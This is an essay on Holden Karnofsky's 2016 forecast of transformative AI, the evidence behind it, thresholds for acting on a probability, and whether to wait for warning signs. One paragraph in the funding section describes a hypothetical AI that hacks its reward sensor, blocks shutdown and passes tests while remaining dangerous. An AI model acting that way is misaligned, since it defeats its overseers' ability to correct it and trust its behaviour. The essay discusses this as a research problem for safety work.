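- **Images.** In an annual contest to label photographs, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015. A trained person's was 5.1%. An answer counted as an error if the correct label was missing from the system's five best guesses.
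- **Speech.** On a standard set of recordings, the transcription error rate fell from about 24% to about 16% in 2011, when researchers switched to deep neural networks, and to about 8% by 2015.
- **Go.** AlphaGo won four of five games against the top professional Lee Sedol in March 2016.
- **Video games.** A single design learned to play many Atari games at a roughly human level without specialised tuning for each one.

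The notes to the post make these results look less general. The image systems did badly on pictures very unlike the ones in the contest, so they did not match people at recognising images in general. The Atari researchers trained a separate copy of their system on each game, and Open Philanthropy remarked that a single copy that could play them all would have been extremely impressive. It was also debatable whether AlphaGo's success should have surprised anyone, given how much money and hardware had gone into it. The list does show that one method could learn many different tasks with little adjustment, which is more or less what the second view of the brain would lead one to expect. But the tasks were mostly perception and games, and Karnofsky understood that researchers were struggling to combine deep learning with logical reasoning, which a machine scientist would presumably need a great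 deal of.

### Surveys and hardware as weak support

Karnofsky's post discussed surveys and hardware trends first because he expected many readers to look for them, but he gave them much less weight than the conversations. The best survey he had was Müller and Bostrom's poll of the most-cited researchers, whose median and mean answers both put a 10% chance of HLMI within 20 years of 2016. He read Muehlhauser's hardware review as showing that affordable computers might already match the processing power of a brain, or had a reasonable chance of doing so within 20 years. This removed one possible objection but did little else to support a short timeline, since nobody knew how to write the software.

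His main complaint about the surveys was that respondents had probably answered off the cuff. Good forecasters usually break a hard question into smaller parts, and he saw no sign that these respondents had. He also worried about errors in both directions. Like Muehlhauser, he thought respondents might be unusually enthusiastic about AI, but they might also extrapolate from past progress and forget how fast the field was growing. Google had bought DeepMind for $500 million, and the backers of OpenAI, then a new laboratory, had committed $1 billion. Averaging the estimates could also mislead, because a few researchers might be working on a method general enough to succeed, and an average would give their estimates no extra weight.

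Karnofsky preferred even these surveys to brief public remarks by famous researchers. Andrew Ng, for example, had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and suggested such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Karnofsky thought this plausible for some kinds of AI but could find no systematic argument for it.

### Past false alarms

People sometimes told Karnofsky that he should heavily discount what AI researchers thought, because they had been wildly overoptimistic before. Muehlhauser had looked into this for Open Philanthropy and found that excitement about human-level AI had peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1962, for example, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be tackling the hardest problems in science by 1978.

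But Muehlhauser also found that people often exaggerate how bad the early forecasts were. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, only 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50. Experts became more guarded after that. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area, and by 1984 senior researchers were warning of a coming "AI winter".

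Karnofsky concluded that there had been at least one real false alarm, and admitted a substantial chance that his own organisation would have believed it. He did not think one such episode was strong evidence against his view. This seems right, although it also means there is little track record to judge by. If the 1960s were the only earlier time when many leading researchers expected human-level AI within a couple of decades, then such expectations were wrong the one time they were tested. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of a chance from so little data. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the share of successes. After one failure this gives 1 in 3, and it would take eight failures in a row to bring it down to 1 in 10.

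The rule is generous to new claims, and a lower starting number would also be reasonable. Karnofsky also claimed much less than Good had. If well-calibrated forecasters give events like this a 10% chance, about nine in ten of them won't happen. Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) reviewed the wider record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because they were often too vague to check.

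### The burden of proof

Another objection was that an event as extreme as a new industrial revolution needs extraordinary evidence. Karnofsky agreed up to a point, but replied that two comparable events had already happened in the last 10,000 years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that the second began within the last 300. Each had sped up innovation and so arguably made another more likely. He had also met very few people who thought transformative AI was highly unlikely within the next few centuries.

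The historical rate alone gives less than 10%. Two events in 10,000 years imply about a 0.4% chance in any 20-year period. One event in 300 years implies about 6%, but starting the count just before the event inflates that figure. Both figures also cover transitions from any cause, not only AI. Still, these precedents make a starting probability of one in a million unreasonable.

Agreement about the next few centuries doesn't determine the probability of HLMI in the next 20 years either. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave HLMI a 90% chance of arriving well within 200 years. If the yearly chance is constant, a 90% chance within 200 years implies a 21% chance within the first 20. But a bell curve centred 100 years away, with a standard deviation of 30 years, puts nearly all its probability within 200 years and only 0.4% within the first 20. Choosing between these curves requires evidence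 about the state of AI research in 2016, and Karnofsky relied mostly on his advisers for that.

### What would have lowered the estimate

To show that he had not just picked a number that felt safely modest, Karnofsky described findings that would have lowered his estimate. It could have been much lower if the list of core open problems had been longer and more varied, or if the people who wrote the list had given lower probabilities. Less importantly, he would have thought quite differently if surveys had put the date for a 10% chance much later, or if hardware had clearly been several decades away from matching the brain.

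This test is useful because it shows that the investigation could have reached the opposite conclusion. However, an outsider could check only the surveys and the hardware, which mattered less. The two most important findings came from the same six people, so they were not independent. Someone who already expected transformative AI soon might well write a shorter list of obstacles.

### What an outsider could check

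Karnofsky did not expect his post to convince many readers, and went through the argument to show which parts they could verify.

| Step in the argument | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI is possible in principle | Talk to experts in several subjects, who he thought would mostly agree |
| Surveys and hardware trends offer weak support | Search for the published work and read it |
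| A few general methods might be enough | Talk to experts, who he thought would mostly agree that the question was open |
| Deep learning had made major advances | Read Dewey's list, with technical help, and decide how impressive they were |
| The core open problems might be solved within 20 years | Become an expert, or get to know some well enough to trust them |

To accept the last step, a reader had to trust that the advisers were among the stronger researchers in their fields, were sensible about which abilities would be hard for AI, knew enough other people to hear of any important insight, and accurately reported which of their opinions were widely shared. Karnofsky believed all this after spending a great deal of time with them, but he could not pass that experience on to his readers.

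The advisers also influenced earlier steps. Dewey's list of advances relied on their impressions of what had surprised the field, and one item, a speech recognition system that beat trained people on three of four tests, came from a paper on which Amodei was the first-named author. Karnofsky had met all three advisers through a community in which concern about AI was already common, and by 2016 he was giving that community's arguments more weight than before. This doesn't mean the advisers were wrong, but their list of problems, their probabilities and their reading of recent progress should count as closer to one piece of evidence than three.

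Karnofsky and his colleagues described their main conclusions to a significant number of other AI researchers, in confidence and often in a hurry, and saw few signs that anyone found the conclusions clearly unreasonable. This was a weak test, because a researcher who privately thought the chance was 3% might not have called 10% clearly unreasonable, especially in a short conversation.

Readers had some access to the earlier discussions through Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015), which contains notes from two meetings with Karnofsky that spring. The topics listed in Open Philanthropy's summary include areas of research, possible applications and goals that other funders neglected, but not when transformative AI might arrive.

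Secrecy about such views seems to have continued. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher and critic of Open Philanthropy, started a discussion of its record in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). One participant recalled a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory, and the hosts may not have been among the 2016 advisers. If the account is accurate, some people had reasons to keep their forecasts private that were unrelated to the forecasts' quality.

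A sceptical reader in May 2016 could reach 10% either by trusting Karnofsky's judgement of his advisers or by taking Müller and Bostrom's survey more or less at face value, which Karnofsky had advised against. The second way soon became somewhat easier, because the much larger survey that Grace and her colleagues were starting that month also produced a combined forecast that passed 10% well before 2036. A reader who discounted surveys as heavily as Karnofsky did, and who had never met his advisers, had good reason to think that transformative AI within 20 years was possible but little reason to prefer 10% to 3%. The 1% floor needed much less trust, because a reader could defend it using only the historical precedents, the published progress in deep learning and the lack of any good argument that human-level AI was centuries away.

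## When a probability is high enough to act on

Someone who accepted Karnofsky's 10% in 2016 still had to decide whether to act on it. Most people would hang out washing on a day with a 10% chance of rain but wouldn't board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Whether to act depends on how bad the outcome would be, how much money or effort the precaution takes, and how well it works. With numbers for these, a funder can calculate how high a probability has to be before an action is worth its cost.

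### The action threshold

Suppose a funder is considering a research programme to make advanced AI less dangerous. The calculation needs five quantities:

- p, the chance that transformative AI arrives within the window, here 20 years
- q, the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does arrive
- r, the share of that risk that the programme would remove
- L, the loss from a catastrophe, in money
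- C, the cost of the programme

Without the programme, the expected loss is p × q × L. The programme removes a share r of that loss, so its expected benefit is p × q × r × L. A funder who cares only about expected value should go ahead if this benefit exceeds C, or equivalently if p exceeds the action threshold, C / (q × r × L).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the programme costs $100 million, the loss is $10 trillion and q is 5%. A programme that removes 0.5% of the risk is worth 5% × 0.5% × $10 trillion, or $2.5 billion, if transformative AI arrives. Its cost is 4% of that, so the threshold is 4%, and a 10% estimate is above it. A programme that removes only 0.1% of the risk is worth $500 million if transformative AI arrives, which raises the threshold to 20%, well above a 10% estimate.

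Changing q as well gives a wider range of thresholds.

| Chance of catastrophe given arrival | Threshold if the programme removes 0.1% of the risk | Threshold if it removes 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 20% |
| 5% | 20% | 4% |
| 20% | 5% | 1% |

If six people all put the chance of arrival at 10% but each believed a different cell of this table, three would fund the programme and three would not. The decision also depends on which of Karnofsky's two lower bounds a person accepts. The 1% he was highly confident about is enough to break even in the bottom right cell. A threshold of 4% or 5% requires a probability closer to the 10% he was less certain about.

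Calling a probability "non-negligible" means little unless the writer also says what action is proposed. A 3% chance of arrival is enough to justify a programme with a 1% threshold but not one with a 20% threshold. Karnofsky did better than most by defining "nontrivial likelihood" with numbers, but he did so only for p. An error in r matters as much as an equal proportional error in p, because the formula multiplies its terms. Few people could say in advance whether a research programme would remove 0.5% or 0.1% of a risk, and in the example that difference is enough to reverse the decision.

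### Weather forecasts and medical treatment

Meteorologists have a simpler version of this rule, called the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to work by Ångström in 1922. Someone responsible for a road can pay C to treat it against ice, or do nothing and lose L if ice forms. Over many nights with a 10% chance of ice, treating the road costs C each night, and doing nothing costs 10% of L on average. Treating the road is therefore cheaper on average whenever the chance of ice exceeds C/L.

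Richardson was answering a common complaint that probabilities are no use to people who have to make yes-or-no decisions. The rule turns any probability into a decision, but each user needs a different threshold. The few studies he cites put C/L at 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel to load on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. Acting on a 10% chance is quite ordinary in these trades. It is well above the threshold at which a raisin grower should act, though a road authority should wait for a slightly higher chance.

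He also compared yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead with probability forecasts. The yes-or-no forecasts did not benefit users whose C/L was below about 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose a suitable threshold. A best-guess year for AI has the same defect as a yes-or-no forecast. Someone who hears "2050" and plans as though nothing will arrive before then is in effect using a threshold of 50%, which suits only people for whom the precaution costs about half as much as it would save.

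Doctors face the same problem when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease. Pauker and Kassirer worked out a threshold for treatment in the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat at any probability of disease above 10%.

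The medical formula is the weather rule in another form. Treating a road on a night without ice wastes C, so H is C. On an icy night, treating the road saves L but still costs C, so B is L − C. Putting these into the medical formula gives C/L.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of a diagnostic test, which produces two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test and act on the result in between. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risk, and on the treatment. A funder's nearest equivalent to a test would be more research into when AI might arrive.

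Djulbegovic and colleagues also give a version that closely resembles the formula for AI. The threshold is the harm done by the treatment, divided by the product of the share of the risk that the treatment removes and the harm the disease would do. They add a weight for patients who mind the side effects more, or less, than the disease. Clinical trials can measure the share of the risk that a treatment removes, but no trial can do this for a programme of AI safety research.

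They also warn against counting the same thing twice. Doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot by finding the clot, which is the event the drug should prevent, so a doctor who includes the clot in both the probability and the harm will get the wrong threshold. A similar mistake can occur with p and q. Karnofsky thought a globally catastrophic accident was plausible only for certain kinds of AI, not for everything he would count as transformative. A forecaster who counts many kinds of system as transformative should therefore have a higher p and a lower q than one who counts only the most dangerous kinds. Combining one forecaster's p with the other's q would overstate or understate the risk.

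Both precedents involve repeated decisions, so people can reasonably choose the policy with the best average result. Transformative AI will arrive at most once, but a large foundation can still appeal to averages if it makes many unrelated bets. Open Philanthropy described its approach as "hits-based giving", in which a few great successes make up for many failures. An individual who gives up a career for one such bet has less reason to be neutral about risk.

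### How large a loss to assume

The $10 trillion in the example is low compared with other estimates of what a catastrophe would cost. Richard Posner, an American judge and economist, made several such estimates in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. Insurance Journal (2017) reports that he valued a life at $2 million, so an asteroid strike that killed 1.5 billion people would cost $3 quadrillion. At a probability of 1 in 250,000 a year, the expected loss is $12 billion a year.

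If L is $3 quadrillion, the threshold for the less effective of the two programmes above falls from 20% to about 1 in 1,500. Whether the chance of AI within 20 years is 10% or 3% would then hardly matter, since both are far above the threshold.

When nobody knows the probability, the rule can still show how much a precaution must reduce it to be worth the money. In a talk covered by Reason, Posner put the cost of a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion. The federal government was then spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. That research pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by at least 1 in 500,000. A reader who has no idea how likely the attack is may still have an opinion about whether $2 billion can lower the chance by that much.

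Posner used $7 million per life this time, and added $300 trillion for pain and suffering. Differences of this kind support a complaint in *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book. Parson agreed that each of Posner's risks deserved more attention, but thought that the arguments for each were ad hoc, and that Posner had developed his general framework thinly and applied it unevenly. Posner had also set superintelligent machines aside because they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat, a reason closer to a date than to the probability his own method called for.

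### Karnofsky's case for funding

Karnofsky used his estimate in a second 2016 post, subtitled *The Philanthropic Opportunity*, which explained why Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority that year. He judged the cause on importance, neglectedness and tractability, the three criteria that Open Philanthropy applied to every cause, and did not write out a formula or give values for q, r or L. The criteria correspond fairly well to the terms above. Importance covers p, q and L. Tractability and neglectedness both affect r, since a given sum should remove more of a risk when the problem is easier and fewer people are already working on it.

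Karnofsky argued that the stakes were far higher than those of any US policy issue his organisation had looked at, including reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He reasoned that a 10% chance of the work being relevant within 20 years made it worth a tenth as much as if relevance were certain, but he thought the stakes more than made up for that.

But the 10% is only part of the discount, because transformative AI might arrive and do no great harm. Karnofsky expected progress in AI to be good on balance. He worried mainly about misuse of very powerful technologies and about accidents in which a capable system pursued a badly specified goal. He guessed that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely, since people would take precautions, but he had found that opinions on this differed very widely. If the chance of great harm given transformative AI were 5%, the full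 discount would be 200-fold instead of tenfold. He said he had allowed for uncertainty about the size of the risks but didn't say by how much, so readers could check only part of the calculation.

Karnofsky also compared AI with other developments that might transform the world, such as extremely cheap clean energy, radically better manufacturing, or a much greater ability to modify the human body and brain. In his first post, he wrote that he did not think most of these were much more likely than transformative AI over the next 20 years. The main exception was pandemics, which were already one of his organisation's focus areas.

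The case for neglectedness was simpler. In 2015 MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million, according to GiveWell. Elon Musk had paid for most of a three-year programme of research grants but was turning his attention to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. He admitted that the AI laboratories might pursue every useful line of work themselves, which would make his organisation's efforts unnecessary.

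Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He had given a lot of weight to the argument that researchers' methods would be so different by the time transformative AI arrived that any technical work done in 2016 would be irrelevant. He changed his mind for two reasons. The first was the probability that transformative AI would arrive soon. Methods have less time to change in 20 years than in 100, so work on the systems of 2016 was more likely to be useful if arrival was early. In the formula, r is higher in the scenarios that p describes. The second was that he had learned of technical problems that seemed worth working on however long AI took.

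One of these problems concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. A program that plays a video game can do this only by scoring points. A more capable system acting in the real world might find that it could make its reward sensor always report the maximum, and then prevent anyone from switching the system off. It might not do this until it was quite sophisticated, so it could pass its tests and still be dangerous in use. Karnofsky thought people could immediately start looking for designs that avoid this behaviour. Even if their solutions turned out not to apply, the work would help build a community of researchers who might be needed later.

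He chose a 20-year window because he believed philanthropy had often taken a very long time to produce results, especially when a donor mainly helped an organisation or field of research to grow. A foundation that needs 15 years to build up a field should treat something that might happen in 20 as urgent, although a company or an elected government might see it as remote. A funder with faster methods could reasonably have considered a shorter window.

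Karnofsky also wrote that if the probability had been negligible, AI risk would still have been important enough to be a focus area, but he would not have given it such a high priority that year. His estimate therefore determined how much effort to devote to the cause, not whether to work on it.

At first, the commitment mainly took up the time of senior staff, which was scarcer than money at Open Philanthropy. The organisation could make few grants immediately, and Karnofsky planned to review the allocation of staff after about a year. Because the commitment was fairly small and could be reversed early, it required a lower probability than a large programme of grants would have.

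Karnofsky saw some danger of making things worse. Publicity about AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage, and more of it might lead to premature regulation or turn AI researchers against the subject. If a programme does more harm than good, r is negative, and a higher probability of arrival strengthens the case against it. Karnofsky and his colleagues tried to guard against this by asking 35 AI researchers outside their own circle for their views, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and they spoke to 25. Most seemed supportive but had not thought much about the subject, and a few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

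### The next best use of the money

A programme that returns slightly more than it costs is a poor choice if the same money could do far more good elsewhere. The cost in the formula should therefore be the value of the best alternative use of the money, which for a foundation can be many times the amount it spends.

In 2015 Open Philanthropy set a rough bar for its grants by comparing them with direct cash transfers to very poor people. Average income in the United States was over $34,000, while recipients of the transfers had about $290 a year. If doubling anyone's income does equal good, a dollar is worth about 100 times as much to a recipient as to an average American. A grant that helped Americans would therefore have to produce at least $100 of benefit for every dollar spent. By 2019 the charities that GiveWell recommended appeared to be 5 to 15 times better than cash transfers, and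 Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* suggested raising the bar from 100 to about 1,000. Open Philanthropy's staff had made rough estimates for 33 of its larger grants in science and US policy. All 33 cleared 100, but only eight cleared 1,000, and the estimates were probably too optimistic.

The table below applies these bars to the invented programme that costs $100 million and removes 0.5% of the risk, with q still at 5%. The second row uses Posner's loss from the asteroid strike. The third uses the same number of deaths but values each life at $9.1 million, near the top of the range that US regulators have used.

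| Loss from a catastrophe | Threshold if benefits need only exceed the cost | If they must be 100 times the cost | If they must be 1,000 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 4% | Never worth it | Never worth it |
| $3 quadrillion | 0.013% | 1.3% | 13% |
| $13.7 quadrillion | 0.003% | 0.3% | 2.9% |

With a loss of $10 trillion, the programme fails the stricter tests even if transformative AI is certain to arrive. With a loss of $3 quadrillion, a 10% estimate is enough to meet the bar of 100 but not the bar of 1,000. Valuing lives at the higher figure makes it enough to meet both. A person who thinks 10% is obviously enough is probably assuming a very large loss, a weak alternative, or both.

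These figures are illustrative. Karnofsky published no such calculation for AI. By 2019 Open Philanthropy had also stopped formally applying the 100-fold bar to all its giving, because the bar could not easily account for benefits to animals and future generations. Counting future generations would also make L much larger, and that increase might outweigh any plausible rise in the bar.

Other catastrophes also complicate the comparison. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue that conventional cost-benefit analysis can fail for global disasters because each possible catastrophe affects how much it is worth paying to avoid the others. They conclude that governments should consider these risks together. If Martin and Pindyck are right, the threshold for acting on AI risk depends partly on what people are doing about pandemics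 and asteroids.

### Work that also pays off later

The formula so far gives a programme no credit if transformative AI arrives after the window. This is too strict for research that would still be useful in 40 years, or for training people who will go on to train others.

The less effective programme in the first example removes 0.1% of the risk and has a threshold of 20%. At a 10% chance of arrival within 20 years, its expected benefit is $50 million, half its cost. Suppose there is also a 60% chance of arrival after those 20 years, with the same q and L, but most of the work will be obsolete by then and will remove only 0.02% of the risk. This adds 60% × 5% × 0.02% × $10 trillion, or $60 million. The total benefit is then $110 million, slightly more than the $100 million cost, so the programme is just worth funding. If the 60% stays fixed, the near-term threshold falls from 20% to 8%.

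More than half of the benefit in this example comes from late arrival, but the programme would not be worth funding without the near-term benefit. If the late benefit alone exceeded $100 million, the programme would be worth funding whatever the near-term probability, although that probability could still affect how the programme ranked against others. Karnofsky's view of the cause as a whole was close to this second case.

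### The Future Fund's published thresholds

Funders rarely say which probabilities would change their plans. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, did in 2022, when it offered prizes for analysis that would change its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the prizes, said better answers might alter how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. He gave the following figures.

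| Proposition | Current probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |

Anyone whose published work moved one of these probabilities to a threshold would win $500,000. The prize rose to $1.5 million for moving the first or third below 3% or above 75%. Beckstead described the probabilities as his own betting odds, which he considered fair, and they did not come from a detailed model. He used "AGI" to mean AI that could transform the world as much as programs able to replace any worker for $25 an hour or less. This definition is close to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI.

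The Future Fund's lower threshold for 2043 is a 10% chance within about 20 years, which matches Karnofsky's lower bound over nearly the same window. In 2016 a probability of at least 10% had helped to make AI a top priority at Open Philanthropy, whereas a fall to 10% would have made the Future Fund reconsider its plans. These positions are compatible, because Karnofsky was mostly committing staff time, while the Future Fund was deciding how to spend very large sums. Beckstead also said only that the fund's thinking would change significantly at 10%, not that it would stop working on AI.

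The prizes covered p and q but not the rest of the formula. One commenter pointed out that the rules seemed to exclude arguments that nobody could do much about the risk, or that some other danger was more pressing. A convincing argument that r was close to zero would apparently not have qualified, though it would have been a better reason to redirect the money than a fall in p from 20% to 10%.

Another commenter wanted the fund to pay for small changes in probability too, in proportion to their size. Someone replied that small changes are worth disproportionately little. Moving a probability a tenth of the way to a threshold affects only about a tenth as many decisions as moving it the whole way. Those decisions were close calls, so getting each one right gains only about a tenth as much. The small change is therefore worth roughly 1% of the full one.

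FTX filed for bankruptcy before the contest closed and the Future Fund's staff resigned, so Beckstead thought it very unlikely that anyone would receive a prize. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a smaller successor contest, with $225,000 in prizes for six essays. It asked entrants for the probability of AGI by 2043 and of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. Like the Future Fund, it did not ask how much anyone could reduce the risk.

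## Whether to start early or wait for clearer signs

A programme is worth its cost if the probability is above the action threshold, but that doesn't mean it should start immediately. A funder could keep the money and spend it only if AI began to look close.

Waiting works if a recognisable signal gives more warning than the time the work takes to produce something useful. Suppose a research field takes ten years to build. If funders wait for a signal that gives three years of warning, the field will be ready seven years too late. If the signal gives fifteen years of warning, they can safely wait, provided they notice it and respond within five years. Stuart Russell made the same point in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), writing that when to start worrying about a problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the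 problem will arrive.

Waiting for a signal is better than starting the invented $100 million programme immediately only if the signal has more than about a 63% chance of appearing in time, given that transformative AI arrives. This assumes there are no false alarms. The programme removes 0.5% of the risk and is worth $2.5 billion if AI arrives within 20 years. At a 10% chance of arrival, starting immediately has an expected benefit of $250 million and a net gain of $150 million. A funder who waits pays only if the signal appears, but gets nothing if AI arrives without one. If s is the chance of a timely signal, given that AI arrives, waiting has an expected benefit of s × $250 million and an expected cost of s × $10 million. Waiting is therefore better if s × $240 million exceeds $150 million.

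Work done after the signal may also be more effective, because people will know more about the systems they are dealing with. If so, waiting can be justified even if the signal is less reliable.

| Effectiveness of later work, compared with work done immediately | Chance of a timely signal above which waiting is better |
|---|---|
| The same | 63% |
| Twice as effective | 31% |
| Ten times as effective | 6% |

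Two essays from the period gave opposite answers by focusing on different parts of this calculation. In 2014 Ord argued that later research might well be ten times as valuable as earlier research. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that people should not expect a signal at all.

### Yudkowsky's case against waiting for a signal

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire as the room filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time.

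Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look panicky, so they stay calm and check how others are reacting, while the others do the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He thought many people who called AI timelines too uncertain to act on were really afraid of looking foolish. To test this, he asked readers to imagine that everyone on Earth gave AGI a 50% chance within some number of years and agreed on the right response. A reader who would then feel comfortable acting was not held back by doubts about the date.

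Grace (2021), the fullest reply to the essay, accepts that embarrassment makes people less cautious but disputes the essay's account of fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was also ringing. Grace suspects that real alarms mostly help by waking people up or alerting them to a fire they haven't seen, and that people often leave because an authority expects them to. The experiment may also apply less to obvious danger. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which the presence of others did not discourage people from intervening in violent or dangerous emergencies, and could even encourage them. This limit does little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument, because people could easily disagree about whether AI in 2017 was dangerous, as they could about the smoke.

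Yudkowsky's next argument borrows a comparison from Russell. If astronomers detected an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a newspaper article by Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), used an earlier version in which humanity answers a message from the aliens by asking them to call again when they arrive. Yudkowsky added that anyone with a serious plan to wait should have a schedule of what to do and how long before the landing to start, and he knew of nobody who had written one for AI.

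The comparison to aliens arriving in thirty years shows that an event that far away can still matter now. It doesn't settle the case for AI, because the aliens are certain to come and their arrival date is known. Russell's later example, an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, has the same weakness. If AI has a 10% chance of arriving at an unknown date, a funder still has to weigh the cost of starting early against the chance that clearer signs will appear.

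Yudkowsky used examples from the history of technology to show that signals are hard to recognise. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Most people learned that atomic weapons existed from the headlines about Hiroshima. Yudkowsky argued that "I don't see how to do it" feels much the same fifty years before an invention as two years before. He did not claim that inventions always arrive soon after an expert calls them distant.

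Michael Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020) checks these cases and finds them less clear than they look. The evidence for Wright's prediction is his own recollection in a 1908 speech, and he may just have been expressing frustration when he made it. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy annoyed Szilard and helped provoke the discovery that refuted it. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked what he meant, said 10%. Events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, so this may not have been a bad forecast. Another physicist, Isidor Rabi, replied that 10% "is not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". Karnofsky made much the same argument about AI in 2016.

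Aird's more important objection is that people chose these examples because the experts had been wrong. Someone looking for four striking failures could probably find them whether experts were right 1% of the time or 99%. The cases show that a technology can arrive with little warning, but a funder can't use them to estimate how often that happens. One reader replied that an expert who says "remote" and means 10% misleads the public as badly as one who is mistaken. That is a good reason not to rely on experts' casual remarks, even if their private probabilities are sound.

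### Why experts might miss the signs

Yudkowsky also argued that the date of an invention depends on what the best-informed people know, while most forecasts come from people who know less. Three months before the first reactor ran, Fermi could see how to build it, but a physicist outside the project might still have thought it was decades away. A reader named Sarah, who worked on applications of AI and expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did, thought his argument gave too much weight to secret progress. New papers from the top conferences surprised her about as often by how little AI could do as by how much, which she would not have expected if hidden research were far ahead.

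Yudkowsky also considers the difficulty of current research a poor guide to how far off AGI is. Researchers at the frontier always find their work hard, because nobody pays them to do what has become easy. But their tools improve quickly. People he asked on Twitter commonly guessed that one computer science graduate could do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks five years earlier. Researchers who judge how far off AGI is by how hard it would be to build with current tools will therefore tend to overestimate the distance.

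Yudkowsky had tried to get experts to be more specific. At a conference where most members of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive achievement they were very confident AI would not manage in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems were then scoring between 50% and 60%, and within months one reached about 70%. The prediction still held, but Yudkowsky thought the silence showed that the panel had no detailed model behind its confidence about the longer term. The silence gives his view some support, though a person can reasonably be more confident that AI will not manage a very hard task in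 ten years than that it will not manage an easy one in two.

He concluded that nothing short of a working AGI would make everyone agree that it was time to act. He expected progress to become more dramatic as AGI approached, and some sceptics to shorten their estimates to 15 or even 10 years, but he thought prominent researchers would still dispute every sign. He also doubted that a society that ignored the early evidence would respond sensibly to later evidence. At MIRI he had noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to do so a year later. He advised anyone who intended to work on AI safety later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they could, and then to publish it, however bad it was.

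Grace answered that societies often respond to danger without any single alarm. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA before most of their colleagues, and concern spread as they investigated and argued. Grace expected concern about AI to spread in a similar way, probably too slowly. She also pointed out that someone whose best guess is that nothing needs doing shouldn't start acting just because no alarm is coming. In the calculation above, a low value of s removes the case for waiting, but the programme must still be worth its cost.

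### A forecast that never gets closer

In the discussion under the essay, Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's work on the theory of agents, modeled an event that gives no warning as rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of further rolls is 20 at the start and stays 20 after every failure, even immediately before the roll that succeeds.

If AI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, the expected wait stays at 20 years until it arrives. A sensible forecaster would always say "about 20 years", so a funder who planned to start when the forecast fell to ten years would never start. This also gives a more charitable explanation for the drift Muehlhauser had noticed in past forecasts, because forecasters who believed in a constant yearly chance would have pushed their dates a year later with each year that passed.

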